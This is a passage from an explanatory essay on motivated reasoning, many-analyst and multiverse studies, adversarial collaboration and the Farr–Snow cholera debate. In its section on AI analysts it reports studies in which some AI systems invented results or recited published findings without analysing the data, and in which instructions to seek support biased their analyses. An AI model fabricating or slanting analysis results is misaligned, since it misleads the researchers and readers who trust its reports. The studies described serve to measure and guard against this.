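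The evidence that the students' views moved apart is also weaker than it looks. Lord and colleagues asked them how much their views had changed, rather than comparing their answers before and after. Someone who has just thought of several objections to a study may feel more certain without having changed position. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured attitudes both ways. People again said they had moved further apart, but their answers before and after showed no such change.

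Another weakness is that every student read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, used similar materials but randomly varied the evidence. Nearly 700 people read two reports, which could both favour deterrence, both count against it, conflict or be inconclusive. In one of the reports, for example, the murder rate was higher in the state with the death penalty in eight of ten pairs of neighbouring states. Participants rated their belief that the death penalty reduces crime on the same seven-point scale before and after. Each report had roughly these effects:

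| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Report finding that the death penalty deters murder | +0.30 | +0.11 |
| Report finding that it does not | −0.18 | −0.50 |

Both groups moved in the direction of the evidence. They moved more when the report was unwelcome, but with only 121 conservatives, that difference could be due to chance. Attitudes to the death penalty changed less than beliefs about deterrence, which is not surprising, since many people support or oppose the penalty for reasons unrelated to crime rates.

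Guess and Coppock found much the same in two larger experiments. Videos that argued against a higher minimum wage reduced the wage Democrats wanted by about $1.40 an hour, and videos in favour raised the wage Republicans wanted by about 80 cents. The other experiment, on gun control, showed a hint of backlash among people who considered the issue unimportant, but it disappeared after a correction for the number of groups tested.

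People who see evidence against their view don't usually become more convinced of that view. People who disagree can still end up far apart, though, because a shift of half a point on a seven-point scale is too small to end most disagreements.

### Skin cream and gun control

In the death penalty experiments, people judged whether a study was good. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked which conclusion the numbers supported. This question was narrower and had a definite answer. One version of the study was about a cream for skin rashes. The original table did not include the percentages in the last column.

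| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People who used the cream were less likely to improve than those who didn't, as you can see by comparing the proportion who improved in each group. Two tempting shortcuts give the opposite answer. One is to look only at those who used the cream, many more of whom got better than worse (223 against 75). The other is to look only at those who got better, since more users than non-users did (223 against 107).

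In a second version, the same numbers showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. For each topic, the researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban had done well and sometimes that it had done badly. They also tested everyone's numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

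Kahan and colleagues predicted that the most numerate people would be the most divided over policy, whereas they should be the least divided if people disagree because they are bad at interpreting data. One person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on the law, but the wrong opinion could lose that person friends. People therefore have a reason to reach the conclusion their group favours, and numerate people are better equipped to do it. They can accept a shortcut's answer when it is welcome, and when it isn't, they can do the harder calculation and discover that the shortcut was wrong.

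Overall, 59% of answers were wrong. Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% gave the right answer about the cream, but only 57% did about gun control. Kahan and colleagues estimated that people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. For people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. The researchers called this pattern "motivated numeracy".

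The finding became famous because it implies that teaching people to handle numbers could make political disputes worse. But that implication depends on the difference between 25 and 45, which the experiment estimated at 20 points, give or take 16, so the true difference could have been as small as 4.

### Repeating the experiment

Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported in 2017 that they had failed to replicate the effect. In an email that appears in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), Kahan objected that their sample differed from his in size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and politics. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) adds that Ballarini and Sloman were mainly testing a way to reduce bias. These criticisms are fair, since a small sample with few highly numerate people could easily miss the effect.

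Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed a test to meet them. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as large as the original, and checked its suitability with one of the original researchers. Participants saw Kahan's numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

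People were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. This gap was almost identical at every level of numeracy, and more numerate people did better whether or not they would have liked the answer. On gun control, the gap was smaller among the more numerate half (2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points), although this difference could have been chance.

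Stagnaro and colleagues also counted other teams' earlier attempts to replicate the numeracy effect. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results. Even the simpler effect of politics doesn't always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables about subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of them.

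The result can depend on how researchers measure belief. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 Americans and found motivated numeracy when they grouped people by their prior views on gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity. The first finding is not yet strong support for Kahan, because their registered prediction concerned political outlook, and participants answered correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing.

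Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, moved the test to Britain. Their political table showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms. They compared people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which includes respect for tradition and support for harsh punishment. These were the shares who answered correctly at the first attempt:

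| | Correct answer: extremism rose | Correct answer: extremism fell |
|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | 54% | 31% |
| Low authoritarianism | 52% | 71% |

Each group did better when the answer fitted its outlook, though the difference among people high in authoritarianism could be due to chance. Numeracy did not increase the bias. Over two attempts at the skin cream problem, this same group was right 68% of the time when the cream helped and 36% when it did harm. They had no obvious political reason to favour the cream, so some of the difference on the prayer rooms may have had nothing to do with politics either.

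As of 2026, there is reasonable evidence that people make more mistakes when the correct answer is unwelcome, at least on some topics. The largest and most representative test to date did not support the claim that numerate people are more prone to this.

### Making the answer easier to see

Gustafsson and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. In their first experiment, they showed people the same table again with a paragraph that explained how to calculate the percentages and gave the results. Accuracy across both topics rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias shrank only slightly. In their second experiment, they put the percentages in the table itself, and the bias fell substantially. The paragraph probably helped less because many people skipped it.

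Making the numbers more extreme doesn't seem to help as much. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues that used tables with a much clearer contrast, such as 20 against 10 in one row and 15 against 15 in the other. People got more answers right, but the bias declined only a little. They still had to work out that they should compare proportions.

Yu and Opfer replaced the table with two lines of equal length, one for each group of cities or patients. Each line had a green part for cases that improved and a red part for cases that got worse, so readers could compare the proportions by eye. Accuracy was 75% higher than with the table, and the gain was similar whether or not people liked the answer. The lines may therefore have made the arithmetic easier for everyone rather than removing a political bias in particular.

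In another case, according to Gustafsson and colleagues, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues gave people an ambiguous forecast that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. People who favoured guns tended to think the higher numbers more likely, and those who didn't favour them tended to think the lower numbers more likely. A graph showing that the middle of the range was most likely greatly reduced this difference but did not remove it.

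### Attention, motive or a reasonable guess

At least three things could explain why beliefs affect how people read data. People with different beliefs may notice different patterns. They may want a particular conclusion and reason towards it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Or they may be unsure what the data show and sensibly rely on what they already believe.

Kahan's original experiment can't separate these. Suppose a liberal wrongly concludes that the gun control study found a fall in crime. She might have noticed only the largest number, or she might have wanted the ban to work. Or she might have got the right answer at first but distrusted her arithmetic. To put numbers on this, suppose she thought there was an 80% chance that such a study would find a fall in crime, and knows that she gets problems like this right 60% of the time. Her calculation points to a rise. The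 odds that the study really found a fall are

(80/20) × (40/60) ≈ 2.7 to 1,

or about 73%. She is right to overrule her own calculation, even though the question was only about what the numbers showed. If she got such problems right 95% of the time, the probability would be 17%, and she should trust her arithmetic.

If this explanation is right, numerate people should be less biased, because they have less reason to fall back on their beliefs. Kahan and colleagues found the opposite. The gun control results from Stagnaro and colleagues fit the prediction, but their results for all five topics together do not, because the bias did not change with numeracy. The explanation also predicts that a clearer table will reduce the bias, as adding percentages did. But motivated reasoning predicts this too, since it is harder to talk yourself out of an obvious conclusion.

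Stagnaro and colleagues measured people's beliefs about gun control separately from their political identity. People were about 8 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics and 6 points more likely when it matched what they already believed about the policy. This suggests that identity has an effect of its own. But a brief measure of belief can't capture everything someone thinks about gun control, so part of the 8 points may come from beliefs the researchers didn't measure.

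*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains why no single measure of a person's motives is ideal. Party can help predict reactions to many topics, but it misses the conservatives who strongly support climate policies and the liberals who oppose them. Asking about the topic itself is more direct but may miss the deeper commitment that makes the topic matter. The motive also doesn't have to be political. A coffee drinker who reads that coffee is unhealthy may look for flaws in the study too.

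It is also unclear how the motive is supposed to work. The philosophers Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre take up this question in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*. In Kahan's account, people check an unwelcome answer more carefully than a welcome one. But people also check a restaurant bill more carefully when the total is surprisingly high or low, simply because a surprising total is more likely to be wrong. To show that a motive is responsible, researchers need to compare people who want different conclusions but started with the same beliefs.

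In 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues tested how being on one side affects the way people read evidence, using a legal dispute instead of a chart. They randomly assigned people to represent either an injured motorcyclist or the driver who had hit him, gave both sides the same case file, and paid them to predict accurately how much a judge would award. When people learned their role before reading the file, the motorcyclist's side predicted about $18,600 more than the driver's side on average. When they learned it afterwards, the difference was about $6,900. Because the roles were random, earlier beliefs can't explain the larger gap, so knowing which side they were on must have changed how people read the file.

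Even this doesn't rule out attention, because a motive could work through it. People who want to win may notice the facts that help them. To test this with the student election, researchers could promise some people a small prize if Blue wins and others the same prize if Green wins, then show them all the bar chart. If the prize changed which pattern stood out, motive would be directing attention. If the two groups' predictions still differed after the researchers marked both patterns on the chart for everyone, the cause could not simply be that people had overlooked one.

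## How far trained analysts diverge on one dataset

Most people in the skin cream and gun control experiments had no special training in data analysis, and each table they read had one correct answer. Professional researchers have that training but face many more choices. A many-analyst study measures how much those choices matter by having many teams independently use the same dataset to answer the same question. Two ordinary studies may disagree because they observed different people, but here any disagreement must come from how the teams analysed the data, including any mistakes they made.

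### Red cards and immigration

In the best-known early example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Their estimates, as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the median of 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for dark-skinned players. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant difference. Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors. Neither their expertise nor their prior expectations explained much of the spread in estimates.

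In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive, though most were close to zero. The organisers recorded more than a hundred decisions the teams made, such as which countries to include. These decisions, together with the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

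That figure makes the results sound more arbitrary than they were. No single decision mattered much, but *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that a later simulation found that combinations of decisions explain much of the meaningful variation.

### One hundred published claims

The organisers of these studies may have picked unusually difficult questions. To get a more typical picture, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, randomly sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and picked one claim from each. They recruited 457 analysts, who carried out 504 reanalyses, at least five for each claim. Each analyst received the original paper and its data, tested the claim however they thought best, and reported one main result.

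To compare results from different methods, Aczel and colleagues converted them where possible to a common scale called Cohen's d. For two groups, this is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The researchers counted two estimates as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, 0.05 corresponds to 3.5 mm.

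| | Share |
|---|---|
| Estimates within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Estimates within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
| Reanalyses with the same conclusion as the original | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims that every reanalyst supported | 34% |
| Claims that more than half of the reanalysts supported | 80% |

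Two thirds of the estimates fell outside the narrow range, and all the reanalyses fell inside it for only 5 of the 95 studies with a usable original estimate. A reader of a single paper has little reason to think that another competent analyst would have got the same number.

But the analysts rarely contradicted the original claim outright. Of the 382 reanalyses that found an effect, 371 (97%) found it in the original direction. The 24% also includes results that hardly differ from the original, because an analyst may call an estimate inconclusive if it shrinks slightly and its margin of error now just includes zero. So these results are fairly reassuring to someone who only needs to know whether a teaching method helps or harms, but much less so to someone deciding whether it helps enough to justify its cost.

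It may seem odd that analysts agreed with the original 74% of the time but were unanimous on only 34% of the claims. Unanimity is a demanding standard, though. If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only

0.74⁵ ≈ 22%

of the time. The actual figure is probably higher because some claims are more secure than others.

Analysts unanimously supported nearly half of the claims from experiments but less than a third of those from observational studies, perhaps because experiments leave them fewer decisions. Results from large samples varied about as much as results from small ones. Analysts who considered themselves highly skilled in statistics diverged from the original study as often as the others did.

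The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 against 0.43 in the original papers. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the reanalysts may have favoured ones that gave smaller effects. Journals could also have produced this pattern by preferring papers with significant results, even if no researcher was biased.

The true amount of disagreement could be larger or smaller than these figures. Five analysts are unlikely to cover every reasonable approach, and they had all seen the original analysis, which may have influenced them. The organisers also left out studies whose data they couldn't get or whose results they couldn't reproduce. On the other hand, some analysts may have wanted to find something new, and some will have made mistakes.

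Analysts also diverge outside the social sciences. Gould, Abbott and Zitomer (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, recruited 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists to work on two unpublished datasets. The 141 usable estimates of how the number of siblings affects the growth of young blue tits ranged from large negative effects to a few statistically significant positive ones, but the average was clearly negative. The 85 estimates of how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings were mostly weak and averaged close to zero, though about a third were statistically significant in one direction or the other. The blue tit results show that analysts can disagree widely about the size of an effect while their combined estimates can still answer the question. A reader who saw only one of the significant eucalyptus results would have overestimated how much the data could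 show.

### Whether researchers' politics affected their results

In the immigration study, the organisers asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used these answers to compare 31 pro-immigration teams, 9 anti-immigration teams and 31 teams in between, which produced 1,253 estimates in total.

On average, the pro-immigration teams found that immigration slightly increased support for social policies (0.014 on the study's scale) and the anti-immigration teams found that it slightly reduced it (−0.019). This gap of 0.033 grew to 0.085, give or take about 0.06, when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size. They traced about two thirds of the larger gap to combinations of five choices:

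- whether to merge the survey questions about different social programmes into one score;
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net migration each year;
- whether to use a statistical model that allows for variation between countries and years;
- whether to include every available country;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones.

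Breznau and colleagues had originally concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain the results. Borjas and Breznau argue that this was because the earlier analysis adjusted for the teams' choice of statistical model. If politics affects the results by influencing that choice, the choice is a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide the effect of politics, just as grouping patients by their final blood pressure hid the benefit of the drug.

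This is a good argument against the earlier analysis, but it doesn't show that politics had an effect. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but found that they depended on how Borjas and Breznau had classified the teams' disciplines. The adjusted analysis compared teams within the same category, and four teams were each alone in theirs, so their 80 estimates, which went against the claim about politics, effectively dropped out. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored these estimates, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they calculated and weighted the estimates as Breznau and colleagues had done in 2022.

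Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no coding error and that their conclusions needed no correction. In the original paper, the effect was significant in 88% of 883 versions of the analysis, by a fairly lenient standard. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the critics ran 84 versions and found a significant effect only in the original analysis and two close variants. Each side could call its own result robust because the two sides had chosen different versions to run.

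A result that disappears when someone reclassifies four of the 71 teams is fragile, even if the original classification was defensible. But nine anti-immigration teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so this fragility doesn't show that politics made no difference. Even if the gap is real, other differences between the teams could explain it, because the researchers' politics weren't assigned at random.

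### Running every combination

In a multiverse analysis, one researcher can run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results, instead of recruiting many teams. In an invented example, five pupils had tutoring and five did not, and all ten took a test before and after the tutoring period.

| Tutored: before → after | Gain | Not tutored: before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
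| 50 → 58 | 8 | 60 → 62 | 2 |
| 56 → 60 | 4 | 64 → 67 | 3 |
| 60 → 66 | 6 | 58 → 60 | 2 |
| 44 → 50 | 6 | 70 → 71 | 1 |
| 40 → 36 (Ella) | −4 | 48 → 60 | 12 |

Ella signed up for tutoring but went to only one session. To find out whether tutoring helped, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. List the decisions and the options for each. Here the researcher can compare final scores or gains, keep Ella or leave her out, and use the mean or the median.
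2. Form every combination. Three decisions with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses.
3. Run them all. For example, the mean gain with Ella included is 4 for tutored pupils and 4 for the others, so the estimated effect is zero.
4. Sort the results from lowest to highest and show which choices produced each one.

| Effect of tutoring | −10 | −5.5 | −4 | −3 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
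| Final scores or gains | final | final | final | final | gain | gain | gain | gain |
| Ella | in | out | in | out | in | out | in | out |
| Mean or median | mean | mean | median | median | mean | mean | median | median |

A chart of this table is called a specification curve. It plots the estimates as dots from lowest to highest, usually with their margins of error, and marks underneath show the choices behind each dot. The chart shows that tutoring looks harmful in every comparison of final scores and in no comparison of gains. The other two decisions change the size of the estimated effect but never make an apparent harm look like a benefit.

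The number of possible analyses grows quickly as researchers consider more decisions. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reanalysed a study, co-written by one of them, of how automated testing affects the way programmers review one another's code. Nine decisions, each of which could change the outcome, gave 3,072 analyses, and only six of these reproduced the published results.

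A multiverse analysis covers only the choices someone thought to include. It also does not replace a sensitivity analysis for hidden causes, because an unmeasured confounder could bias every result on the curve.

### Different questions and weak analyses

Four of the results on the tutoring curve, half of the total, show harm, and all four come from comparing final scores. The tutored pupils started 10 points behind on average, so this comparison mixes the effect of tutoring with the earlier gap, and these analyses deserve less weight than the others. Without them, the results run from 0 to +4. With so few pupils, that range is compatible with no effect, but it does not suggest that tutoring did harm.

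Keeping or excluding Ella raises a different problem, because it changes what is being estimated. Researchers who include her estimate the effect of signing pupils up for tutoring, even if some don't attend, while those who exclude her are trying to estimate the effect of tutoring on pupils who do. Two researchers who get different answers may therefore both be right.

In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) think the red card teams diverged mainly because the research question was ambiguous. It could mean whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards overall, or whether a referee treats them more harshly for the same foul. Someone asking the second question would want to adjust for how a player behaves on the pitch, but someone asking the first might not. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed the question precisely and chose adjustments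 to suit it, the results varied only within a narrow range.

*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) made a similar objection to the immigration study. The study offered teams two measures of immigration and six measures of support for policies, including healthcare, pensions and housing, so they were testing several hypotheses. A country can have many long-settled immigrants and few new arrivals, and its voters may want to spend more on pensions but not on housing. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had deliberately copied a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

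Both sides have a point. If published papers often leave unclear what they are estimating, readers face this uncertainty, and knowing its size is useful. But the remedy is to ask a clearer question. Averaging the answers wouldn't help, because the average of an effect on pensions and an effect on housing may not answer any question people had.

The weaker analyses are harder to remove, because researchers disagree about which ones they are. Reviewers' ratings don't seem to solve this. Gould and colleagues found that analyses with unusual results were no more likely to receive poor reviews, and Aczel and colleagues found no sign that poor statistical practice explained the disagreement between analyses. Most of the analyses may have been defensible, or reviewers may be poor at spotting the bad ones.

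*What's a multiverse good for anyway?* sensibly argues that a multiverse can help researchers reflect on and criticise an analysis, but will not persuade opponents who disagree about which analyses belong in it. It is also a poor basis for a conclusion if the analyses estimate different things. Borjas and Breznau's dispute with their critics fits the point about persuasion well.

### AI systems as analysts

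Organising dozens of human teams to analyse one dataset can take years, but AI systems that write and run their own code can now do similar analyses in hours. Researchers can also randomly assign different instructions to these systems, which they can't easily do with scientists' beliefs.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four AI models. They used the red card data, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American survey data on whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that better match their general ideology. They told the models exactly which quantity to estimate. The analyses still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and in the television example the valid estimates ranged from negative to positive. Uncertainty about which quantity to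 estimate therefore can't explain all the disagreement, at least among AI analysts.

The systems received one of five sets of instructions. Some were neutral, some described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and some told the system to look for analyses that would support it. The most aggressive version encouraged the system to keep trying until it found support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instructions than under the sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a much smaller difference. This fits the finding that human analysts' expectations barely predicted their results in the red card study, and it suggests that actively searching for a result biases an analysis more than expecting one does.

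Some systems invented results or repeated published findings from memory without analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another AI system audit each analysis. It read the full record, including code and output, and checked whether the reported numbers were real, whether they estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion followed. The auditor rejected about a third of all analyses. It rejected 21% to 23% of those done under neutral, sceptical or favourable instructions, but more than half of those in which the system was told to look for support. Removing the rejected analyses reduced the effect of the instructions but did not eliminate it.

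Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own analyses, the lowest rate of the four, and 48% of those from the model it rejected most often. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but it could also have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself.

The choice of model can matter as much as the instructions. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for a large American investment fund and asked them to test six hypotheses about the market. One hypothesis was that trading volume had grown. Agents that counted the dollars traded typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted the shares traded found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true if the share price rose. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates of volume.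 Of the 150 agents, all built on Anthropic's Claude models, 60 counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 when Gao and Xiao repeated the test with agents from OpenAI.

Those OpenAI agents agreed much more closely about volume, but only because nearly all of them had picked the same measure. Similarly, all 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, although 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had calculated relative changes instead. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged the agents to fit a straight line. Even so, agreement among many copies of one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who reason independently. However, *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that models can produce different analyses even when a researcher reruns them with identical settings.

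Gao and Xiao also let the agents revise their work. After written reviews from other AI systems, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of results hardly changed. The agents then read the five highest-rated reports. In many cases the spread among agents using the same kind of measure shrank by 80% or more, but the agents seemed to be copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If they had found a good reason to prefer one measure, they should have moved mostly in one direction.

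Gao and Xiao therefore designed a system that screens analyses before anyone sees the results. One agent lists the possible choices for a published study. Another rejects those that fail conditions drawn from the work of Uri Simonsohn and colleagues. Simonsohn's group proposed that each analysis in a specification curve should be theoretically justified, statistically valid and not a duplicate of another. A third agent runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks its code. In one case, this check caught a test that would have produced plausible but meaningless numbers.

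They tried this on ten published papers. The direction of the original result usually held, but the share of analyses in which it was also statistically significant ranged from 0% to 78%. These figures depend heavily on the screening agent's judgement. In three papers it rejected a choice behind the main result, and in others it required a stricter test of significance than the paper had used. Screening before the results are known prevents an agent from rejecting an analysis because of its result, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's standards are right, and experts may still disagree with them.

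A prepared list of choices can also omit important ones. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their AI analyses did not fit their categories, and at least one of those decisions changed the conclusion.

### Picking the convenient result

The experiment with 150 AI agents cost $1,558, or about $10 per agent, whereas the human study that inspired it took roughly 27 years of combined work. Checking a published paper with the screening system typically cost $56. Journals could afford to run such checks routinely, but people who want a particular answer can also afford to use AI analysts.

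Suppose that only 20% of an AI system's valid analyses support some claim. Someone who runs it once will probably not get the desired answer. Someone who runs it ten times has a

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

chance of getting at least one analysis that supports the claim, and can publish that one and delete the rest. An auditor might find nothing wrong with it, because the fault lies in the nine analyses that the auditor never sees. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the full range of results and the exact instructions they gave the AI. That would help with honest researchers, but a dishonest one could still hide the failed attempts, unless there was an independent record of them or a plan registered beforehand.

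Showing readers other reasonable analyses seems to make them rely less on the one they see first. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, asked 48 people what they believed about a question, showed them an AI analysis with an extreme result, and asked again. People who also saw alternative analyses moved less towards the extreme and ended up closer to the middle of the full range of results. Readers rarely thought of specific alternatives on their own. Three alternatives worked about as well as nine, so readers may not need to see every reasonable analysis. But whoever chooses the three could mislead readers by picking ones that agree.

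## Agreeing beforehand what would settle the dispute

People who disagree can stop each other from picking convenient results by agreeing on what would settle the dispute before anyone looks at the data. Psychologists call a joint study of this kind an adversarial collaboration. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, credits the idea to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and says that a third person mediates between the two sides.

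### The procedure

Suppose a town put speed cameras at its most dangerous junctions, and serious crashes there fell by a third. Iris thinks the cameras prevented them. Leo thinks the town picked junctions that had just had an unusually bad year, so crashes would have fallen anyway. They could proceed as follows:

1. They state each reading with its assumptions. Iris assumes that the junctions would have stayed as dangerous as they were in the bad year, and Leo assumes that they would have gone back to normal.
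2. They look for a result on which the readings differ. More figures from the same junctions won't help, because both readings predict the fall. But the town is planning more cameras, and it could draw lots to decide which half of the remaining junctions get them. Iris expects fewer crashes at the junctions with cameras than at the others, and Leo expects no difference.
3. They agree on a measure and a threshold. They will count crashes that put someone in hospital over three years, and the cameras must cut these by at least 10%.
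4. They write down what each of them will conclude. If the difference reaches 10%, Leo will accept that cameras prevent crashes. If it doesn't, Iris will accept that they prevent few or none.
5. They look.

They can work out in advance how much the result should change their views. Suppose they expect about 400 such crashes at the junctions without cameras. If cameras do nothing, chance alone will produce a difference of at least 10% in the cameras' favour about 7% of the time. If cameras prevent a fifth of crashes, a difference that large will appear about 94% of the time. Reaching the 10% threshold therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 13 in favour of Iris's view, and missing it has a ratio of about 15 in favour of Leo's. Once both have accepted these figures in writing, neither can later dispute the ratios without contradicting what they agreed.

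The fourth step brings out objections while people can still act on them. If Leo thinks that drivers will avoid the cameras and crash on other roads, he has to say so before the count, so the count can include those roads.

Preregistration makes the agreement hard to change later. Researchers put a dated plan of their hypotheses, measures and analysis in a public register before they collect or examine the data. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease from before and after 2000, when researchers began to register such trials. They found that 17 of the 30 earlier trials showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, but only 2 of the 25 later ones did. Other things had changed too, but the drop is what we would expect if researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the results for several.

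A registered plan can still be a bad test. Iris could register a plan to count crashes at the original junctions, follow it exactly and get a result that both she and Leo expected, which wouldn't settle their dispute. If they can't agree on one measure, they may have to register several and report all the results, as in a multiverse analysis.

### Double crux

People often find the second step hardest, because they argue about points that wouldn't change anyone's mind. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning, developed a method called "double crux" for this. A crux is a belief that your view on the main question depends on. A double crux is a claim that one person accepts and the other rejects, and either would change their view on the main question if they changed their mind about the claim.

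Suppose Iris wants to keep the cameras and Leo wants to remove them. Each lists the beliefs their view depends on. Iris would give up the cameras if they prevented no injuries, and Leo would accept them if they prevented some. "The cameras prevent injuries" is then a double crux, and the test is worth running. But if Leo would object to cameras on every street corner however many injuries they prevented, the claim is a crux only for Iris. The test could change her mind but not his, and they should talk about surveillance instead.

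Like Chalmers's test for verbal disputes, the method replaces the original question with one that people really disagree about. Its weaknesses are that many views rest on several reasons, none decisive alone, and that people can be wrong about what would change their minds. The evidence for it comes mostly from the experience of people who teach or use it, rather than from controlled experiments.

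### Bad air or bad water

In the 1850s two men came close to agreeing on a test of this kind without quite doing so. William Farr compiled England's death statistics at the General Register Office. After the cholera epidemic of 1849 he grouped London's districts by their height above the Thames and found that the death rate fell with height in a remarkably regular way:

deaths per 10,000 people ≈ 174 × 12.8 / (height in feet + 12.8).

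Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, gives the figures that Farr calculated and those he observed.

| Height in feet | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated deaths per 10,000 | 174 | 99 | 53 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 20 | 6 |
| Observed deaths per 10,000 | 177 | 102 | 65 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 17 | 7 |

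Farr thought rotting matter on the low ground by the river gave off harmful vapours, which became thinner as they rose. The London doctor John Snow thought people caught cholera by swallowing something from the bowels of earlier patients, often in their drinking water. Low districts also tended to have the dirtiest water, so Snow expected much the same pattern. The formula could not show whether air or water was to blame, however well it fitted.

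Snow therefore looked for places where height and water supply did not go together. He pointed out in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) that several large buildings on low ground, which had their own deep wells, had escaped cholera completely or almost completely. Brixton, 56 feet up, lost 55 people in every 10,000, whereas Farr's formula gives about 32. These exceptions were evidence against height as the whole explanation, but Snow had picked them himself, and Farr never claimed that height was the only influence.

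Farr described a better comparison in November 1853, according to Michigan State University's *Historiographical Unpacking*. He wrote that measuring the effect of water would require two groups who lived at the same elevation, with the same space, means and occupations, but drank from different parts of the Thames. He didn't think London offered such a comparison.

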